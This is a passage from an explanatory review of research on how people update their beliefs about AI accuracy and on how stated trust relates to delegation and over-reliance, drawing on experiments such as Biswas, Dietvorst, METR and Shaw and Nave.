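estimated accuracy after = (6 + 9) / (6 + 9 + 4 + 1) = 15 / 20 = 0.75

If she makes only half of this shift, she ends at 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.675. The table shows how she would react to other evidence.

| What she sees | Belief by Bayes' rule | Belief after half the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 60% | 60% |
| One right answer | 63.6% | 61.8% |
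| One wrong answer | 54.5% | 57.3% |
| Nine right answers out of ten | 75% | 67.5% |

On average, participants changed their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule requires. The coefficient was 0.52 (standard error 0.06), where 1 would mean that they followed the rule exactly and 0 that they ignored the evidence.

How much a person should change a belief depends on how firmly they held it. The researchers therefore asked participants before each task what they would think of the AI if its next answer were right, and if it were wrong. Many replies made no sense. Some participants, for example, said a right answer would lower their opinion of the AI. The strictest analysis excluded such replies, leaving 3,430 changes of belief. Looser analyses gave coefficients of 0.47 to 0.49. Even the sensible replies were probably imprecise, which would lower the coefficient,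 so people may learn somewhat faster than half the Bayesian rate.

### From one task to the next

Biswas and colleagues conclude that people carry impressions of an AI over from one task to the next. Participants whose opinion of the AI was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an opinion 3 points higher in the main analysis (a coefficient of 0.296, standard error 0.043) and 4.3 points higher in a simpler one (0.432, standard error 0.045).

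But some people are more optimistic about AI than others, which would produce the same pattern. When the researchers compared each participant only with themselves, the coefficient dropped to 0.041, which is indistinguishable from zero. That comparison probably understates carry-over, because it has only two observations per person.

The random order of the tasks allows a better test. Each extra percentage point of AI accuracy in the previous task raised people's starting belief in the next task by 0.088 points. Someone who came to travel planning from the picture questions, where the AI was right 90% of the time, would start about 5 points higher than someone who came from grammar, where it was right 30% of the time. This carry-over seems real but fairly small. By comparison, people who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of general trust in automation started a task with a belief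 about 8 points higher.

Biswas and colleagues are too strict in treating carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. Participants used the same assistant throughout and could reasonably think that a system that does well at one task is more likely to do well at another. They were wrong in this case only because the researchers had set the assistant's accuracy on each task separately.

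### From beliefs to delegation

These beliefs affected what participants delegated. Biswas and colleagues measured the effects in log-odds, a common scale for yes-or-no choices. Raising a participant's belief in the AI's accuracy from 0% to 100% increased the log-odds of delegating by 1.92 (standard error 0.32), while raising self-confidence by the same amount reduced them by 1.54 (standard error 0.34). For someone who would otherwise delegate half the time, a belief 20 points higher increases the chance of delegating to about 59%, and self-confidence 20 points higher reduces it to about 42%.

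The researchers call belief about accuracy the main driver of delegation. However, the difference between the two estimates, 1.92 and 1.54, is small compared with their standard errors, so the two factors may matter about equally, as they would if people compared their trust in the system with their self-confidence.

People's beliefs about the AI's accuracy clearly matter, but they explain only part of what people delegate, because the task also made a large difference. Among participants with the same belief about accuracy, the odds of delegating were about 3.2 times as high for picture questions as for grammar. In the same analysis, believed accuracy would have to differ by about 65 points to have an effect this large. Some of the gap between tasks may come from self-confidence, which that analysis left out, and some from how much effort the tasks took.

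### Reactions to a system's mistakes

Slow learning seems to conflict with the best-known finding about algorithm aversion, that people quickly abandon an algorithm after seeing it err. In the first experiment in a 2015 paper by Dietvorst and colleagues, 361 people predicted how successful business students had been. Before making the predictions that counted, some saw how well a statistical model had predicted the results of 15 other students, some predicted those results themselves and learned how accurate they were, some did both, and some did neither. Participants then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine their bonus.

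Participants who had seen no results rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5 on average, while those who had seen only the model's results rated it at 2.49. Seeing their own mistakes did not clearly reduce participants' confidence in themselves, even though they were off by about 27 percentiles on average and the model by about 22. Across all five experiments, 83% of those who saw both sets of results saw the model do better, yet they were among the least likely to choose it.

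The loss of confidence in the model may have been reasonable, because participants had read that "thoughtful analysts" had built a sophisticated model and then found that it was often far off. Their mistake was to learn less from their own results, which were worse. In another experiment, with 1,036 people, the loss of confidence was harder to justify. The model's errors were about half the size of the participants', but seeing its results still reduced confidence in it from 3.75 to 3.34.

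These results are compatible with slow learning for two reasons. One is that an error should lower a high opinion more than a success raises it. Someone with a Beta(19, 1) belief expects a system to be right 95% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a right answer raises this estimate to 95.2%, while a wrong answer lowers it to 90.5%. Even if she updates only half as much as she should, her estimate falls by more than 2 points after an error and barely rises after a success.

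The other reason is that a small change in belief can reverse a choice. In the first experiment, participants who had seen no results were more confident in the model than in themselves (3.04 and 2.70), while those who had seen the model's results were slightly less confident in it than in themselves (2.49 and 2.60). Most people who were equally confident in both chose the human, so the model needed a clear lead to be chosen.

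Later studies suggest that people's reactions to errors also depend on what they are used to. In *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) asked 594 people to imagine a college that tested its admissions process on past applications. The process missed 16 of 30 students who had failed to graduate. Participants rated how serious and worrying this was from 1 to 6.

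| | Algorithm made the errors | Human made the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Humans usually do the job | 5.01 | 4.23 |
| Algorithms usually do the job | 4.91 | 4.60 |

Participants judged the algorithm more harshly than the human, but the gap shrank from 0.78 to 0.31 points when they read that algorithms were the normal choice. Tariq and colleagues conclude that aversion to algorithms is partly an aversion to whatever is unconventional. But the gap shrank mainly because participants judged the human more harshly, while they hardly became more lenient towards the algorithm. As AI becomes ordinary, people may therefore become less patient with human mistakes without becoming more forgiving of AI.

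Other recent experiments did not find a general dislike of algorithms or a steady loss of confidence in them. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) ran a preregistered experiment in which people evaluated answers to economic questions, and varied what they knew about the source. Participants did not systematically favour answers from humans. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) kept a system's accuracy constant, but users thought it became less accurate over time when it marked objects in images and more accurate when it sorted texts by topic.

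Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the difference to subjectivity, since people can disagree about which words reveal a text's topic, while a box around an object is either in the right place or not. It may also matter that a misplaced box is easy to see. Users' opinions of these systems changed even though the systems' accuracy did not.

### What readers can tell from an answer

Participants in most of these experiments learned the right answers, but someone who asks a chatbot a question usually has only its reply to go by. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people can judge an answer from its text. They showed participants questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. They compared these estimates with the models' *internal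 confidence*, which they calculated from the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers. Users don't normally see these probabilities.

Participants generally overestimated how often the models answered multiple-choice questions correctly. This may be partly due to the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence, so the models got only about half right. Someone who knew the models from everyday use could reasonably have expected better.

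The choice of questions does not explain why participants were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. Participants' estimates were higher for the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' probabilities therefore contained information about which answers were wrong, but most of it did not reach participants.

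Participants also gave their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, and these matched the model's 82% of the time. When they disagreed, participants were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Since the models were right on about half of all the questions, participants apparently had some sense of when to doubt them but didn't know enough to choose better answers.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one 34, while some replies gave only the answer and the model's confidence level. Participants were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at distinguishing right from wrong. They were less confident when a reply contained uncertain wording, so such wording may be one way to reduce overconfidence. Current models make fewer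 mistakes on such questions, so high confidence in their answers is more justified, but the remaining mistakes are not necessarily easier to recognise.

### Mistaken beliefs about oneself

To delegate well, people need to judge their own accuracy as well as the system's. In one experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues raised participants' confidence in their own forecasts by making a bonus easier to earn. Participants who earned money for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the right answer rated their confidence in their own forecasts at 3.20 out of 5, compared with 2.67 for those with stricter targets. They were also less likely to choose the model, although their confidence in it was about the same. The easier target made the bonus easier to earn with the model's forecasts too, so it gave participants no reason to prefer their own.

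To study how well people decide which cases to hand over, Fügener and colleagues (2022) had people and an AI classify images, and in some groups let one delegate images to the other. The combination outperformed the AI alone when the AI chose which images to pass to people, but not when people chose which to pass to the AI. The participants were not averse to the AI and tried to delegate sensibly, but they often handed over the wrong images because they misjudged their own abilities.

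A hypothetical example shows how much accuracy people can lose when they can't tell which tasks to delegate. Suppose an AI correctly classifies 80% of images, whether easy or hard. A person gets 95% of the easy half right and 45% of the hard half, or 70% overall. If she delegates the hard half, together they get 87.5% right. If she can't tell which images are hard and delegates half at random, they get 75% right, which is worse than the 80% the AI would get alone.

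People can also be wrong about how much a system helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In the trial, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software projects that they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the programmer could use AI tools. The programmers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had reduced their time by 20%, but it had increased it by 19%.

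With only 16 programmers, the size of the slowdown is uncertain. It may have been anywhere from 2% to 39%, but even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% saving the programmers perceived. So even if usefulness explains delegation, it doesn't follow that people delegate the tasks they benefit from delegating. The technology acceptance model is about perceived usefulness, and these programmers perceived a benefit that did not exist.

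The tools have improved since then. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. This time, AI reduced task time by an estimated 18% for the original group and 4% for the new one, although both estimates are consistent with no effect or a small slowdown. METR considers the estimates unreliable because people who expected a lot from AI often chose not to take part. Some programmers did not want to do half their work without it, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The true benefit is therefore probably larger than these estimates, and programmers who wrongly believed in early 2025 that AI made them faster may well have been right a year later.

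People may still not know how much faster AI makes them. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of the value of their work rose by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. Both could be right, because people use AI for extra work they would otherwise not have bothered with, such as an interactive dashboard for their data.

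Some estimates also appear exaggerated. METR examined seven respondents who gave at least two estimates of a tenfold or greater increase in value. It could review published work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the increase. METR's own staff, who knew about the first experiment, gave lower estimates of value than any other group. They may have corrected for a common error or given too much weight to an old result.

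### Why everyday use teaches people little

Participants in Biswas and colleagues' experiment saw the correct answer after every item, so they had unusually good conditions for learning. In everyday use, people often never find out that an answer was wrong. Suppose the analyst's chatbot is right 80% of the time, and she notices 30% of its errors. In 100 answers, she notices 6 of the 20 errors, so the chatbot seems to be right 94% of the time. Even if she follows Bayes' rule, more experience will bring her belief closer to 94% than to the actual 80%.

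Help from a system can also make people less likely to notice their own mistakes. In an experiment reported in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether claims were true. Some had no help, while others could read retrieved evidence, explanations from a language model, or both. Those without help had little confidence in their judgements, whether right or wrong. With help, average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when the judgement was wrong. Someone who feels fairly sure has little reason to check further.

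People also don't see how a task would have gone without the system. A programmer who finishes a task in two hours with AI can't observe how long it would have taken without it. METR could estimate this only because it randomly assigned many tasks to be done with or without AI, which few people do in their own work.

A system's accuracy differs between tasks, and users get more evidence about some tasks than others. The analyst may ask the chatbot to polish twenty emails for every calculation she gives it, so her overall impression will mostly reflect how well it edits emails. Even if she kept a separate record for calculations, she would have few to learn from.

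Companies also replace the models behind their products, which makes old evidence less relevant. Suppose the analyst again starts with a Beta(6, 4) belief and sees 90 right answers out of 100. Her estimate of the chatbot's accuracy rises to 87%. The company then switches to a cheaper model that is right only 70% of the time. If she doesn't know about the change and sees 14 right answers out of the next 20, her estimate under Bayes' rule falls only to 85%, because it still includes the 100 answers from the old model.

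People who have stopped using a system don't see for themselves when it improves. A programmer who gave up on AI tools in early 2025 because they slowed him down may have been right at the time. Unless he tries them again or hears from others who have, he won't learn that they have become faster.

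## Does stated trust predict what people delegate?

In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people delegated more when they thought the AI was more accurate. Most studies ask about trust more broadly, such as how much a person trusts a system in general. On average, people who report more trust delegate more work to the system, but the difference is small.

### Comparing people with each other

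In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed experiments that measured both trust and reliance, and found a low average correlation between the two across people. The first chapter of Patton's dissertation reviews the same question and lists individual results from 14 articles in which participants rated their trust in a system and researchers recorded how often participants used it or followed its advice. The average correlation was 0.15, so differences in trust explained about 2% of the variance in reliance (0.15 squared). Individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71.

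A correlation of 0.15 is weak. If a large group were split in half by level of trust, about 55% of the more trusting half would be among the heavier users, compared with 50% if trust had nothing to do with reliance.

The extreme results come from small samples. The correlation of 0.71 comes from an experiment by Muir and Moray with six operators, and a sample that small could produce it even if the true correlation were slightly negative. When the correlations are weighted by number of participants, the average depends heavily on one study by Chien and colleagues, which supplies five of the 25 correlations and about half the total weight. Without that study, the weighted average is about 0.10.

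Two recent experiments with AI advice found stronger correlations. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked 298 people to imagine working in a student support office and to judge which of 15 students were likely to drop out. An AI gave a prediction for each student and was right about 11 of them. Afterwards, participants filled in a trust questionnaire. Trust correlated at 0.25 with how often they agreed with the AI, explaining about 6% of the variance. Among participants who had answered by themselves before seeing the AI's prediction, trust also correlated at 0.25 with how often they switched to its answer.

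The other experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026), had 208 people decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. The correlation between trust and using the verdict was 0.43, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variance. But the paper also reports negative correlations, from −0.17 to −0.35, within each of the three groups that make up the sample. Since the groups differed little in trust or in their use of the AI, these figures can't all be right. Participants' comments fit the positive figure better. One wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

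That comment suggests that trust may be more closely related to checking a system than to using it. In the same experiment, people who trusted the AI more used the underlying evidence less (a correlation of −0.29). Patton found a similar average correlation of −0.31 between trust and how much people looked at the automation, but from only two studies with 41 people in total.

### Seventeen army aviators

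Among recent studies, one from the US Army found the weakest link between trust and behaviour. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 military aviators complete four simulated trials of about five minutes each. The aviators tracked a target, managed resources, monitored systems and handled communications at the same time. They could hand any of these tasks to automation, which was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% in the other two.

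Before the trials, the aviators rated their general tendency to trust automation, which researchers call *trait trust*. After each trial, they rated their trust in this system, or *state trust*. Aviators with higher trait trust also reported higher state trust, but neither predicted how long they left the automation on, whether they switched it on unprompted, or whether they did so when a message suggested it. Their use of the automation also did not differ clearly between 70% and 90% reliability.

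The task mattered much more than stated trust. Each task came up 68 times (17 aviators in four trials). Aviators delegated resource management on their own initiative 59 times and tracking 51 times, but communications only 25 times and system monitoring 24 times. Workload also affected whether they followed prompts, with an average workload rating of 20.8 when they followed a prompt and 15.9 when they ignored it.

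With 17 people, a correlation has to be above about 0.48 to be statistically significant. The aviators' trust could therefore have had a moderate effect that the study missed. Researchers would need about 350 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.15. The repeated ratings of state trust help a little, but they still come from the same 17 people. The sample is better suited to comparing tasks, because every aviator did all four and the differences were large. The study provides good evidence that the task affected delegation and some evidence that trust was not the main influence on it, but it can't show that trust had no effect.

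### When trust falls but reliance doesn't

People may also keep using a system after they come to trust it less. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens examined experiments that varied the automation's reliability. As reliability rose, trust ratings increased twice as fast as reliance. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed research on AI advice and concluded that falls in reported trust do not consistently lead to matching falls in reliance.

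The evidence behind this second conclusion is thin. Fike and colleagues reviewed six studies, and only one deliberately exposed people to AI errors and measured what they did next. In that experiment (Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, 2024, *Trust and reliance on AI*), people followed AI advice even when it contradicted other information and their own assessment. According to Fike and colleagues, reliance fell less than trust after the errors. Another study in the review, by Fahnenstich and colleagues, varied the risk instead and found that it affected stated trust more than reliance.

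Even if the pattern is real, it may be reasonable. Suppose the analyst at the insurance company classifies 60% of difficult claims correctly by herself, and the system's accuracy drops from 90% to 70%. She should trust it less but still delegate every claim, because it remains better than she is. If its accuracy dropped to 50%, she should stop using it. Her trust should therefore fall gradually, while her delegation should change only when the system becomes worse than the alternative. The aviators may have behaved this way too. Ranes and colleagues suggest they considered both 70% and 90% reliability good enough.

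*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) shows how far people will follow an adviser they distrust. In this experiment, 123 participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. The researchers randomly assigned the assistant to argue for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, and participants learned the correct answer after each one. In the fifth, the assistant always argued against the participant's own answer.

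| Assistant's record in the first four conversations | Likelihood of following its advice in real life (1–7) | Adopted its answer in the fifth conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 4.1 | 95% |
| Right half the time | 3.9 | 80% |
| Always wrong | 2.5 | 61% |

The assistant's record changed both what participants said about it and what they did, as the trust view predicts. But most participants whose assistant had been wrong on all four earlier questions still adopted its answer to the fifth. This may be partly because they felt unsure about the fifth question, with an average confidence of 21% in their own answers. In the fourth conversation, about a question they felt sure of, only 35% of those who disagreed with the always-wrong assistant gave in. The two sets of questions differed in other ways, but Jones and colleagues also found across all disagreements that less confident participants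 were easier to persuade.

### Evidence that trust matters more

The best evidence that stated trust and delegation are closely linked comes from asking people about their trust repeatedly. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) gave each participant 30 problems. Two groups of laypeople answered science questions, and a group of doctors diagnosed patients from their symptoms. Participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and then made a final decision. After learning which answer was right, they rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help them with the task.

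After reporting high trust, participants were more likely to switch to the AI's answer when it disagreed with them on the next problem. The correlations in the three groups ranged from 0.80 to 0.95. Doctors rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

These correlations are so high partly because Srinivasan and Thomason calculated them from averages. They sorted decisions by trust rating and compared the share of switches at each level, which removes most of the variation between individual decisions. Suppose the share of switches rises steadily from 20% at a trust rating of 0 to 60% at a rating of 10, with the same number of decisions at each level. The averages would then correlate perfectly with trust, at 1.0, while the individual decisions would correlate with it at only 0.26.

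The example also shows that a weak correlation can still be useful. Trust would explain only about 7% of the variance in individual decisions, yet people with the highest trust would switch three times as often as those with the lowest. Trust ratings might therefore help a company estimate how often its staff will follow a system, even though the ratings would predict any single decision poorly.

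### Differences between people and changes within one person

Srinivasan and Thomason's figures also combine differences in trust between participants with changes in each participant's trust during the experiment. A made-up example shows why this matters. In January and again in June, the analyst and two colleagues rate their trust in a chatbot from 0 to 10 and record what share of their tasks they delegate to it.

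| | Trust in January | Delegated in January | Trust in June | Delegated in June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The analyst | 3 | 40% | 5 | 60% |
| A colleague with too much work | 5 | 60% | 7 | 80% |
| A colleague who likes writing | 7 | 40% | 9 | 60% |

A survey of the three colleagues in January would find a correlation of zero between trust and delegation, and so would a survey in June. But each colleague delegates 20 percentage points more when their own trust rises by 2 points. Neither survey would show this, because the colleague who trusts the chatbot most also likes writing, and the one with too much work delegates more than the other two in both months. Pooling all six observations gives a correlation of 0.38, which describes neither the differences between people nor the changes within them.

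Research with the simulated pasteurisation plant may contain a real example of this. In Patton's table, the three correlations from Lee and Moray's 1992 study, which compare 18 operators with each other, are all slightly negative. But when Lee and Moray followed individual operators over time, trust and self-confidence together helped predict when each operator used the automatic controllers. Patton and Wickens's low average therefore counts against the claim that more trusting people delegate more, but provides little evidence about whether a person will delegate more as their own trust grows.

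Even if a person's trust and delegation rise together, trust may not be the cause. The chatbot might have improved between January and June, which could raise both. Experiments that change a system's reliability have the same problem. Patton cites three studies in which trust statistically accounted for part of the effect of reliability on reliance. But participants in such studies also see how well the system works, and they may use it more for that reason, regardless of how much they trust it.

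A better test changes trust without changing the quality of the advice. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) came close to this by varying how warm an AI was and how far it adapted its replies to the user. In every version, 38% to 44% of participants switched from approving an expert's position to rejecting it after talking with the AI. The study found no evidence that warmth or personalisation affected reliance by changing trust. Participants who considered the AI more competent relied on it more, but the other kinds of trust measured had no clear effect.

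### Why trust ratings predict so little

Part of the gap may come from how researchers measure trust. Questionnaires contain random error, because people misread questions or answer differently on different days, and records of a few choices contain chance too. The standard correction for this is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(consistency of trust measure × consistency of behaviour measure)

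Consistency is 1 for a measure with no random error and 0 for a measure that is all random error. If consistency were 0.7 for trust and 0.5 for behaviour, an observed correlation of 0.15 would imply a true correlation of about 0.25.

*Restricted range* can also make a relationship look weaker than it is. Participants in an experiment usually work with the same fairly good system, so few of them trust it completely or not at all. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, the average trust rating was 3.22 out of 5, with a standard deviation of only 0.63. If trust varied twice as much in everyday life as in a typical experiment, the corrected correlation of 0.25 would rise to about 0.46, and trust would explain about 22% of the variance in reliance instead of 2%. These inputs are guesses, but they show that measurement problems could hide a moderate relationship, though probably not one so strong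 that trust alone decides what people delegate.

Trust questionnaires can also differ in what they measure. In *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) compared the checklist by Jian and colleagues, which the aviators filled in, with a questionnaire by Chancey and colleagues based on Lee and See's account of trust. The two were only weakly related. The correction above can't fix this, because a questionnaire can give consistent results and still measure something other than what drives delegation.

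Workload may also explain why trust and reliance differ. The aviators followed prompts more often when they were busy, regardless of their trust. In a study by Karpinsky and colleagues that Patton reviewed, people under a higher workload trusted the automation less but also spent less time watching it, presumably because they had no attention to spare. Workload does not always have this effect, though. Patton found only three usable studies that varied it, and their results conflicted.

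People may also delegate to AI they don't trust because they lack a good alternative. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), one participant, a designer with little trust in AI and no expertise in the task, said, "I feel uncomfortable asking AI to do it. But I need to." Participants' trust before a work session correlated with how well they understood the work and how they felt about it, but not with how complete or valid the result was.

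Sometimes a better alternative exists but is unpleasant to use. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) distrusted AI because it made things up and was weak at mathematics, yet they relied on it heavily. They trusted human experts more but relied on them less, partly because asking a person for help was socially harder. These interviews can't show how common the pattern is.

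### General trust and beliefs about the task

Trust questionnaires often measure trust in a system as a whole, but people delegate one task at a time. Raees and Papangelis describe trust as a broad impression and reliance as a choice that people make case by case. The analyst may trust her chatbot in general and still not let it add up claims. This suggests that her belief about its accuracy on a task should predict whether she delegates it, while her general trust should not.

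Biswas and colleagues' experiment supports the first half of this proposal, although participants reported their beliefs just before they chose and may have tried to act consistently with them. The survey by Wheeler and colleagues fits both halves, since respondents' trust in the agent for a task predicted how much of that task they wanted to automate, but their general attitude towards AI did not.

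Jones and colleagues' results also fit, though less clearly. Participants said they were about equally likely to follow the always-right and the half-right assistant in real life (4.1 and 3.9), but they rated the half-right one as wrong more often (4.6 out of 7, compared with 3.0). They also adopted its answer less often in the fifth conversation, although that difference could be due to chance.

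The second half of the proposal is too strong, because general trust in automation also predicted more delegation in Biswas and colleagues' data. General trust may do this by shaping what people expect from a system before they try it on a task. One extra point of general trust went with a starting belief about 8 points higher, which would raise the chance of delegating from 50% to about 54%. A study of 17 people could easily miss an effect of that size.

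## Does greater trust cause over-reliance?

People who trust a system more also use it somewhat more. This does no harm if they rely on it more only when it is right, but many researchers expect them to follow its mistakes more often too. Ibrahim and colleagues, for instance, call over-reliance "the behavioral consequence of excessive trust". That wording makes the link true by definition, but experiments can test whether trust makes people follow a system's mistakes more often.

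### How trust could let errors through

The usual explanation is that someone who trusts a system checks its work less, so more of its errors get past them:

errors that get through = errors made × (1 − share of answers checked × share of errors a check catches)

Suppose the analyst's chatbot gets 10 of 100 figures wrong, and checking a wrong figure reveals the error 90% of the time. If she trusts the chatbot and checks 20 figures at random, about 10 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.9) = 8.2 errors reach her manager. If she is wary and checks 80, about 2.8 do. Her trust affects the number of errors only by changing how many figures she checks, so it would make no difference if her company required her to check 80.

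Evidence that people check automation less when they trust it more comes mainly from eye tracking. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments in which automation helped people monitor a system. Participants who had more trust in the automation's performance looked at it less often. Trust in how it worked or in its designers' intentions showed no such relationship. This makes sense, because a good record, unlike good intentions, is a reason to look less often.

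However, Sato and colleagues noticed the pattern in their earlier experiments and then tested it on the same data, so the result is weaker evidence than a fresh replication. They also measured trust rather than manipulating it, so the study can't establish that trust made people look at the system less. Looking less could instead raise trust, because people who rarely look at a system see fewer of its failures.

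Sato, Chancey and Yamani (2025), in *Automation to Autonomy*, followed 75 people over three sessions. They did a tracking task by hand while a signalling system that was right 70% of the time helped them with a monitoring task. Over time, their trust in the system's performance rose and they looked at the monitoring task less. This fits the explanation that greater trust reduces monitoring, but they may also have become bored, or learned to take in the display with fewer glances. In a driving simulator study of 34 people, *Investigating shifts in driver attention and trust* (2025) found that drivers with higher trust looked sooner, longer and more often at displays inside the car, especially a tablet. Both studies measured trust without manipulating it.

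An operator who monitors a system less is not necessarily over-relying on it. She may check a gauge half as often and still notice every fault, and if faults are rare, she may be right to focus on other tasks.

### Confidence in AI and critical thinking at work

The same idea applies to office work, where checking means thinking about what the AI has written. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot at least once a week. They described 936 real tasks and reported how much critical thinking they had done. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own skills reported more.

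This is a correlation between answers to the same survey. Respondents rated their own thinking from memory, and people who are sure of their skills may also like to see themselves as critical thinkers. As in the eye-tracking studies, paying less attention could also have raised their confidence. The survey also didn't establish whether the AI's output was right. An employee who trusts a chatbot to shorten an email and doesn't think hard about the result probably hasn't over-relied on it. The survey supports the claim that trusting people scrutinise less, but it can't show that they let more errors through.

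### Cognitive surrender

Researchers can most easily study what people do with wrong answers by planting them, because they then know which answers are wrong. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

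In the first experiment, 121 participants had no AI, while 238 could ask a chatbot based on GPT-4o. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

| | No AI | AI available and right | AI available and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked the AI | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Followed its answer, among those who asked | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |
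| Answered correctly | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |

Shaw and Nave randomised whether the AI was right, so its wrong answers caused the loss of about 14 percentage points. Access to the AI also raised participants' average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half its answers were wrong.

After the puzzles, participants answered three questions about their trust in AI. Those whose trust was one standard deviation higher had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. That is the difference between following 80% of the wrong answers and following about 93%. Most studies of trust and reliance have found a weaker relationship. Differences in reasoning ability don't seem to explain it. Participants who did well on a short intelligence test followed fewer wrong answers, but their scores were only weakly correlated with their trust.

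However, Shaw and Nave asked about trust after the puzzles, when participants who had caught the chatbot in several mistakes had good reason to rate their trust in it low. Some of the correlation may therefore exist because resisting wrong answers lowers trust. To rule this out, Shaw and Nave would have had to measure trust before the puzzles, and to show that trust causes over-reliance, they would have had to change participants' trust.

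They call it *cognitive surrender* when people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, and they count every case in which a participant asked the AI, received a wrong answer and followed it. This happened in 73.2% of the cases where the AI gave a wrong answer to a participant who had asked it, across three experiments with 1,372 people. But people often get such puzzles wrong by themselves, and the chatbot gave the same mistake they were likely to make. Some participants may have thought about the puzzle and arrived at 10 cents themselves, so 73.2% probably overestimates how often people stopped thinking.

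### The costs of following bad advice

*Trust and reliance on AI*, an experiment by Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, comes closer to manipulating trust. Participants could earn money, and their choices also affected other people. Merely knowing that advice came from an AI made them rely on it too much, following it even against their own assessment. This often led to worse outcomes for them and sometimes for the other people affected.

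The researchers can claim that this knowledge caused over-reliance. Trust is a plausible reason, but they are inferring it. People may also follow an AI because doing so makes a bad result easier to justify, or because they are curious about what will happen.

Doctors might resist bad advice better, especially if they have learned how language models fail. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that tested this in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half of them received the model's normal recommendations. The other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

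Physicians given sound recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half the cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases would be about 28 points if both groups did equally well on the rest. Physicians given flawed recommendations also named the correct diagnosis as their first choice less often (76.1% compared with 90.5%).

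The trial shows that trained physicians diagnose less accurately with wrong advice than with right advice. It doesn't show that trust was responsible, because the researchers varied the advice and not the physicians' trust. About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted the model, but they may have done so because they had only twelve and a half minutes per patient. The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether physicians with flawed recommendations did worse than they would have alone.

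### Other reasons for following a wrong answer

People who doubt themselves may follow even a system they don't trust much, as the experiment by Jones and colleagues with an always-wrong assistant suggested. The survey of knowledge workers is consistent with this, since self-confidence was associated with more critical thinking. But low self-confidence is sometimes accurate, and people who would have been wrong anyway lose nothing by copying a wrong answer.

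In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, with 485 people, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without AI, they got 32.6% right, compared with 46.9% for those with unlimited time. But they did not ask the AI more often, and they followed its wrong answers about as often (72.3% compared with 74.6%). They were mainly worse at finding the right answer after rejecting the wrong one. Shaw and Nave report that time pressure increased surrender, but they compare surrender with successful rejections, which became rarer.

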